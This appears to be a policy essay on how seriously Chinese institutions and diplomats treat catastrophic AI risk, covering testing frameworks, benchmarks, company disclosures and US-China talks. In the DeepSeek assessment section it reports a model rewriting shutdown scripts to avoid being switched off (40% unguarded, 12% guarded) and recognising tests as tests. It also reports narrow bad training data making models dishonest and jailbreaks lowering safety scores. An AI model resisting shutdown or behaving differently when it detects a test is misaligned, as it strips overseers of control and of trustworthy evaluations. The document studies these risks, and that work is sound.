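Most of the work happens inside established institutions, and 20 of the 28 key groups are at universities. Most of these universities are public, so the state funds much of the research by paying the professors' salaries. But it also pays professors in other fields, such as physics, so a paper on AI risk doesn't by itself show that any official asked for the research or that the Politburo is worried about the subject.

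The Shanghai AI Laboratory is better evidence that Chinese officials take catastrophic AI risk seriously. The state-backed laboratory co-wrote roughly one in ten of the papers Concordia AI counted, and its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Officials probably would not have given him that job if they considered catastrophic risk an unfounded foreign concern. But the laboratory also builds its own models, so its budget can't be treated as safety spending.

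### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a set of procedures that any developer may adopt. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the framework gives each severe risk a "yellow line", which is an early warning, and a "red line", which marks an unacceptable danger. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add safeguards and get more oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to stop developing it or keep it from the public.

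One red line is that a model must not make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Developers can't ethically test this directly, so they give the model questions on dangerous biology and laboratory work, and use its scores to estimate how much it might help a novice. That estimate is the weak step, because a model can know a great deal about viruses and still be useless to someone with no laboratory experience.

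The first tests under the framework covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and the testers couldn't rule out the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. In a later round, the testers found that if even 1–5% of a model's training examples in one subject were bad, the model could become dishonest in other subjects.

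Such results go out of date quickly. According to Concordia AI, the laboratory and two partners tested seven frontier models on realistic hacking tasks in late 2025. The models could exploit some single weaknesses but did much worse in networks with several machines, and none got past real defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. By summer 2026, analysts were comparing how well the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and the best American model could find software vulnerabilities.

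Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models repeatedly and gives each one a risk index for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In one early twelve-month period, the highest index so far rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. These figures track the riskiest model released so far, so they cannot fall even if other companies' models become safer. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices. Since they are among the most capable models, safeguards must count heavily in the index.

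In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July, two days after Xi's speech. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

A severalfold rise is far larger than the 17–50% rise in the earlier period. AI models did improve very fast in 2026, especially as agents, but the jump also coincided with a new version of the platform, and an index can rise because its makers start asking harder questions. Running the old tests on the new models would be the best way to check how much of the increase remains. Crossing a threshold on this platform also doesn't necessarily mean crossing a red line in the Shanghai framework.

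### A test that DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026, reports the most informative single test. DeepSeek commissioned the test for a fee agreed in advance and had no right to revise or veto the findings. The testers used the model only through its online interface and compared it with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and OpenAI.

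The model was behind the best open and closed models in all five areas of dangerous ability tested. It can help a user find and exploit software weaknesses but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and could help with problems such as a laboratory experiment that keeps failing.

In tests for loss of control, the model had little ability to copy or improve itself. But when it ran without guardrails (extra software that screens its inputs and outputs), it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, it did so in 12%.

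I would be easy to quote the 40% as the chance that DeepSeek's model resists its operators, and it would be wrong.

The testers noticed that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test. The 40% figure may therefore be too low, if the model behaves better when it detects a test, or too high, if it treated the scenario as a story and produced the behaviour expected of a rebellious machine. Concordia AI itself advises caution with these results.

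The gap between 40% and 12% matters because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run them without the guardrails. The 12% figure applies to customers who use a guarded service, and the 40% figure applies to anyone who downloads the model and adds no guardrails. Deliberate attempts to get around the model's safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

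This is only one model from one company, and at least seven Chinese developers now produce highly capable systems, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It is still a useful precedent because a leading Chinese company paid outsiders to look for loss of control and let them publish what they found, apparently without the government requiring it.

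### What CAICT tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is much closer to the state. The first version of its AI safety benchmark, launched in April 2024, included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. ChinAI is a newsletter in which Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI.

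Ding had thought the benchmark was shrinking, because an update in May 2025 covered only hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact. He corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) after finding detailed tests of coding models that he had missed.

For those tests, CAICT examined 15 open models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". The testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code.

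The first task gave the worst results. Concordia AI reported that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused more sophisticated prompts less than 40% of the time. When testers asked them to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted in 53.7% of cases. The tests are solid evidence that a state institute takes misuse for cyberattacks seriously, since it spent time and money on them and published poor results for China's best-known models.

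The numbers are less useful for choosing a model because, as ChinAI notes, CAICT anonymised most of its results. For example, it reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced 200% more harmful content when people tried to trick it, but did not name the model.

CAICT invited companies to register for another round of tests in June and July 2026 and offered certificates to those that took part successfully. Topics include AI on smartphones, automated security testing by agents, and how much coding an AI system can do on its own. Participation is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can opt out.

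Content also remains a large part of the work. CAICT and Ant Group studied the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes before it answers. They found that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk". Safety researchers elsewhere read the same kind of text for signs that a model is planning to deceive someone.

In its November 2025 report, CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Critics of Chinese AI safety have said much the same, but the observation carries more weight coming from the institute that runs many of the tests. CAICT has since added deception and loss of control to its benchmark.

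### How CAICT ranks the risks

The same report contains the ranking that gave loss of control a medium-low priority. According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT's researchers combined severity, likelihood and technological maturity to produce the ranking.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks already present in current systems (no example given) | High | High | High | High |
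| Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Loss of control over a self-aware, highly general AI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |
| Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or with limited effects | Limited | Not specified | Low | Low |

This is a sensible way for an institute with a limited budget to begin, because it can measure data leaks and malicious code today but would struggle to design a test for a machine that doesn't exist.

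However, the method is biased against future dangers. For a new technology, likelihood and maturity are nearly the same thing, because a disaster that depends on an immature system is unlikely while the system is immature. Counting both lowers the score twice for the same reason, so even the most severe risk can hardly reach the top of the list before the technology that causes it arrives.

That matters because governments can't respond to every risk quickly. A ministry can order a company to fix a leaking chatbot within days, but finding a reliable way to stop a disobedient AI system may take years of research. The ranking leaves out how long preparation takes, which it should include if it is meant to guide preparation.

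It also combines loss of control with self-awareness. An AI agent can rewrite the script that would shut it down without being aware of anything, as far as anyone knows, and the DeepSeek test suggests that current models sometimes do. Had CAICT listed "systems that resist shutdown" separately, the likelihood and maturity would both have been higher by late 2026, and the priority with them. (The report does have another category, "alignment resistance", for models that resist attempts to correct their behaviour, which would be a better home for such cases.)

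CAICT's "very high" severity label covers anything from a bad accident to the end of civilisation, so its ratings can't show how much larger one risk is than another. Suppose a data leak is certain to cost a billion yuan, while a loss of control has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing a hundred trillion. The expected cost of the loss of control is a hundred times greater. CAICT's researchers might fairly answer that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, but that uncertainty also makes "low" a poor estimate of the likelihood.

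The ranking is better evidence of state interest than most speeches because it puts the risks in order. People close to the industry ministry accepted loss of control as a real risk but ranked it below chatbots that leak information. Another CAICT report from 2025 had authors affiliated with the industry and police ministries and listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models, according to ChinAI. So officials who work on AI were at least reading and writing about the subject before Xi spoke about it in Shanghai.

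### What companies promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including through red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues see a possible reference to catastrophic misuse in the July 2025 update.

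Outsiders can rarely tell whether the companies keep these promises. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

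The percentage is somewhat unfair to the companies. The nine of them had 857 models, about 95 each, so the list must include many small or minor ones, and some date from before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone published such tests. A figure for each company's most capable model of the past year would be fairer. Nine results by launch day is still very few, and the small models can't explain why flagship models were so often released without any.

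Companies may also test in private. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly checked its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. Publishing the November 2026 assessment was therefore a change for the company, although it came out well after the model did.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, grades companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mainly on public documents and also used a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies completed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral didn't reply.

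Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic got the highest score and that the whole industry did badly on "existential" threats. Because the reviewers depend on what companies disclose, a firm that tests carefully and publishes nothing will look much like one that doesn't test. The grades are better evidence about openness than about safety. In the December 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the reviewers noted that Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risks.

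In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and efforts by the makers of Kimi to curb its use for cyberattacks. Thorbecke (2026) argues in a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

It is uncertain how much of this comes from the state. According to ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said in an interview that Chinese rules don't require regular red teaming of frontier models and rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems promptly. If so, DeepSeek probably paid for a test at least partly for commercial reasons. Foreign customers want reassurance, and a company that expects stricter rules may prefer to learn about its problems early.

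### What surveys asked

Surveys show that the Chinese public is positive about AI. In a 2024 poll by the research company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos polls people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole. The answers are also weak evidence of how people view severe risks, since someone can enjoy a translation app and still worry about engineered viruses.

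In a smaller and more direct poll in April 2023, the Center for Long-term AI, which Zeng Yi runs in Beijing, questioned 566 people online about that year's open letter asking for a six-month pause. About 27% supported the pause, and more than 90% wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public services. The respondents were probably more interested in AI than most people, and the poll dates from a few months after ChatGPT appeared, so the exact figures don't matter much. But the gap between them suggests that these people wanted rules far more than a pause.

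A 2016 survey is relevant to CAICT's judgement that loss of control is unlikely soon. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers how long it would be before machines did every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 28 years among those with a first degree from China and 76 years among those with one from the United States. The question did not cover danger, and a decade of progress has made all such answers obsolete. But the result counts against the idea that Chinese scientists have always regarded very capable AI as a distant Western preoccupation.

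Public opinion probably didn't prompt China's leaders to talk about losing control of AI. If they had been following the polls, they would have promised more AI and better consumer protection, and left the issue of loss of control to scientists.

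## China's conduct in international talks on AI safety

Since 2023 China has signed most of the major international statements on AI that its diplomats helped to negotiate. None of them obliges Beijing to test a model, share the results or withhold a model from release, so its signatures are weaker evidence of what it wants than its refusals, its spending and the subjects Xi raised with American presidents.

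| Date | What China did | Share on severe risks | Share on development, markets and export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Signed the Bletchley Declaration | Most | A little |
| May 2024 | Met US officials in Geneva | Part | China protested against US restrictions |
| May 2024 | Attended the Seoul summit, didn't sign the ministers' statement | Much | A little |
| July 2024 | Sponsored a UN resolution on building AI capacity | Very little | Nearly all |
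| November 2024 | Agreed with Joe Biden on human control of nuclear weapons | All | None |
| February 2025 | Signed the Paris summit statement | Very little | Much |
| July 2025 | Presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan | One point of 13 | Most |
| July 2026 | Founded an AI organisation with 29 other countries | Unclear | Probably most |
| September 2026 | Agreed to an AI dialogue and incident channel with the US | Probably most | "Benefits" of AI; chip controls kept out |
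| November 2026 | Xi raised AI with Donald Trump in Shenzhen | All of the AI passage | None in the AI passage |

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were particularly worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and systems that don't follow human intentions. China's delegate, the vice-minister Wu Zhaohui, argued in his speech that all countries, whatever their size, have an equal right to develop and use AI.

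On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. China wasn't part of that agreement, but the British had limited the session to like-minded countries, so China's absence doesn't show that it refused to join.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, for instance when it could help someone make a chemical weapon or could evade human oversight. China attended but didn't sign the statement.

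China may have disliked the idea of thresholds. But Zhipu AI signed the summit's separate commitments for developers, which also involved thresholds, and it is unlikely to have done so against Beijing's wishes. The hosts had also left China out of the leaders' session the day before, so resentment at being excluded is at least as good an explanation.

China signed the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. The declaration was mainly about access to AI, sustainability and work, and the British government complained that it did not properly cover national security. China's signature is evidence of little except that it liked being part of an agreement that the United States had stayed out of.

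China has been warier of international statements about military AI. It signed a general call for responsible use in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed blueprint that about 60 countries endorsed in Seoul in September 2024. Neither China nor the United States signed the statement at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026.

### At the United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's text. The Chinese resolution is nearly all about training, infrastructure and sharing technology. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, an indirect objection to export controls.

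The Assembly went further in August 2025, creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities and risks but can't inspect a laboratory or tell a government what to do. It also doesn't cover military uses. In February 2026 China voted for the list of panel members, while the United States was one of two countries to vote against it.

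Supporting the panel had very little downside for China. Independent scientists might publish something embarrassing about Chinese models, but they would have to rely on what companies and other researchers disclosed.

Beijing still says it wants the UN to be the main place for AI diplomacy. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether talks between China and the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China upholds the UN's role as the "main channel" and is also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, so a government that wants their support would naturally favour the UN, while one that mainly feared a model escaping human control would probably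 start with the few countries that can build one.

### The Action Plan and the Shanghai organisation

China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. That point covers risk assessment, testing, emergency response and sharing information about threats, and it proposes testing platforms whose results several countries would accept. Most of the other points are about data, computing infrastructure, energy, open-source software, industrial uses and help for developing countries.

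The safety point is short but substantive, because mutual recognition of test results would require governments to agree on what counts as dangerous. But it sets no deadline for any country and does not require anyone to submit a model.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai a year later. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement with China. Of these four, only China has companies near the frontier of AI, so an agreement among the members to limit frontier models would bind mostly Chinese firms. That may be one reason not to expect such an agreement soon.

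State media described the new body as an intergovernmental organisation that promotes global AI governance. That description could cover common tests for dangerous biological knowledge, or just common technical formats and a yearly conference. When Li proposed the body, Chinese officials talked about practical cooperation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, and aligning rules and standards. Of these aims, only aligning rules and standards leaves much room for addressing severe risks.

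Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, calls the organisation a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to set up such bodies haven't been very successful, though she finds this offer more attractive than most. She wants to see a broader range of countries join before she concludes that it is gaining support.

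George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng and Chan that the organisation could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain, Australia and India. On that view, both governments are recruiting partners and customers, and safety is not the main purpose of either group.

The aid China has offered so far fits this interpretation. In his July speech, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI tool that warns of dangerous weather. If Beijing spread the places evenly over some 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight a year. The weather tool could save lives in a flood, but it does not address the dangers of AI itself.

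Xi also asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, a complaint China often makes about American chip controls. Three months later, Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which suggests that Beijing objects mainly to controls aimed at China.

One of China's proposed principles could get in the way of serious safety agreements. In the same forum, Johanna Costigan of DigiChina points out that the CAC's July 2026 initiative on AI agents has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". The principle will appeal to governments that are tired of lectures from Washington or Brussels. But a government could also cite it to keep out inspectors, whose job is to tell governments when their arrangements aren't good enough.

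### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which Biden and Xi had agreed to the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side, led by a foreign ministry official, protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and repeated that the UN should be the main channel. The two sides announced no agreement and held no second round under Biden.

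Any Chinese delegation would probably have complained about the chip controls, which were less than two years old and were doing real damage to Chinese companies. The complaint is therefore only weak evidence that Beijing was not eager to discuss runaway AI.

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only promise on record before 2026 that China made directly to the United States and that solely concerns a catastrophic risk. The agreement includes no way to verify that either side is keeping it. Neither government had said it wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so neither gave up anything it was known to want.

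It came two months after China declined to sign the Seoul blueprint on military AI. Beijing may prefer to settle military questions with the only rival it regards as an equal. It may also be willing to accept only one narrow limit.

### The 2026 talks

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Specialists writing for DigiChina were unsure how promising the new channels for consultation were, but a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

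The details took four months. On 20 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in Manhattan that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry then confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. ("First" presumably means the first under that arrangement, since it ignores Geneva.)

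Putting AI in the trade talks involves Bessent, who is much more senior than the officials who went to Geneva and can get a decision from the president. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging one concession for another, and either side could hold up an agreement on rogue AI agents to get a better deal on tariffs.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight. The governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", to hold the next exchange in November, and to create a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the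 new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The White House published a slightly different version. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. More importantly, Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear which incidents are serious enough to use the channel or what the two sides would have to tell each other.

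The value of an alert system depends mostly on which incidents countries have to report. A Chinese model that broke out of a test environment and attacked an American bank would surely qualify. A model that broke out but was caught within the laboratory is a harder case, because reporting it would give a competitor useful information about the model and the laboratory's security. But a warning could also do the most good in that case, since American laboratories might be about to make the same mistake.

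On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

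Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's remarks on AI in one sentence, between his remarks on online fraud and Taiwan. He said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control. He didn't connect this with chips, open markets or poorer countries.

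AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an interview in which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This would go well beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024. However, Xinhua's English account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement, so the evidence for it is one American official's description.

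Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The words "major" and "involved" can both be interpreted broadly. For example, an officer with twenty seconds to approve an AI system's list of targets is involved in the decision but doesn't really control it.

### What each explanation predicts

China may take part in these talks because its leaders share the concern about severe risks from AI. It may also want international standing and customers for its technology, especially in developing countries. The stronger the concern about risks is relative to these other motives, the more willing China would probably be to make sacrifices for safety.

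| Step | If China shares the concern | If China wants standing and customers | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspections | Offers them on equal terms | Avoids the subject | No known offer from China or the US |
| Shared test results | Exchanges results with Washington | Prefers general talks and training courses | Plans to exchange methods; a few companies publish results |
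| Limits on its own models | Holds back dangerous models even if sales suffer | Keeps releasing them | Draft export controls; open releases continue |
| Warnings of incidents | Reports accidents, even embarrassing ones | Sets up a channel and rarely uses it | Channel agreed, thresholds unclear |

China's record on steps that would require sacrifices fits the second explanation better. China has not opened a laboratory to foreign inspectors, and DeepSeek, not the government, paid for the published test of its model for loss of control. The proposed export controls seem aimed mainly at keeping know-how at home, and they exempt online use, which lets companies keep their customers abroad. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group observes in the DigiChina forum that China still imposes only "modest requirements" on the underlying models.

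This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a frightened government might behave in much the same way. If Beijing thought advanced AI could escape control, it would still have little reason to stop while American companies carried on, and even less to open its laboratories without getting access to American ones. So if Beijing does share the concern about AI safety, we should expect it to make sacrifices only if the United States makes them too.

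Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public while his officials discussed them with the Chinese. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi can call for human control of AI without giving anything up, as long as he can be fairly sure that Trump won't ask him to sign anything strict.

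China doesn't reject international inspections on principle. As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it lets inspectors into its chemical plants, where they can take samples and count tanks. Inspecting AI would be harder, because an inspector would need access to a company's most valuable secret and could not easily check whether another copy of the model existed elsewhere.

Xi's choice of audience is some evidence that his concern is real. The week he left the risk out of his APEC speeches, he raised human control with Trump, whose country has the most advanced models. Lu thinks China also wants to reassure foreigners, such as the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who asked the UN for red lines on AI in 2025. That motive would explain Xi's speech in Shanghai better than his one-sentence remark to Trump, although Xinhua published the remark and it made Xi look like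 the responsible one.

China also kept the talks separate from its dispute over chips. In Geneva its diplomats had protested about American restrictions, but in September 2026 they accepted an agenda without chip controls and agreed to Bessent's channel within a week of his proposal. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened the rules again, extending them to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xi still asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety.

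In July 2024, by contrast, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States had sold weapons to Taiwan, so it is willing to give up a safety dialogue in protest. Its restraint in November suggests that it now values the AI talks for themselves, or that it didn't want to endanger the tariff cuts the two sides were still negotiating, and the second reason is probably enough to explain it.

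The incident channel will provide better evidence once an incident occurs. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a working line. The Pentagon said Beijing declined the call. If a Chinese laboratory loses control of a model and Chinese officials tell Washington before journalists or American spies find out, they will have made a real sacrifice for the sake of safety. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could at least agree on which incidents the two sides must report.
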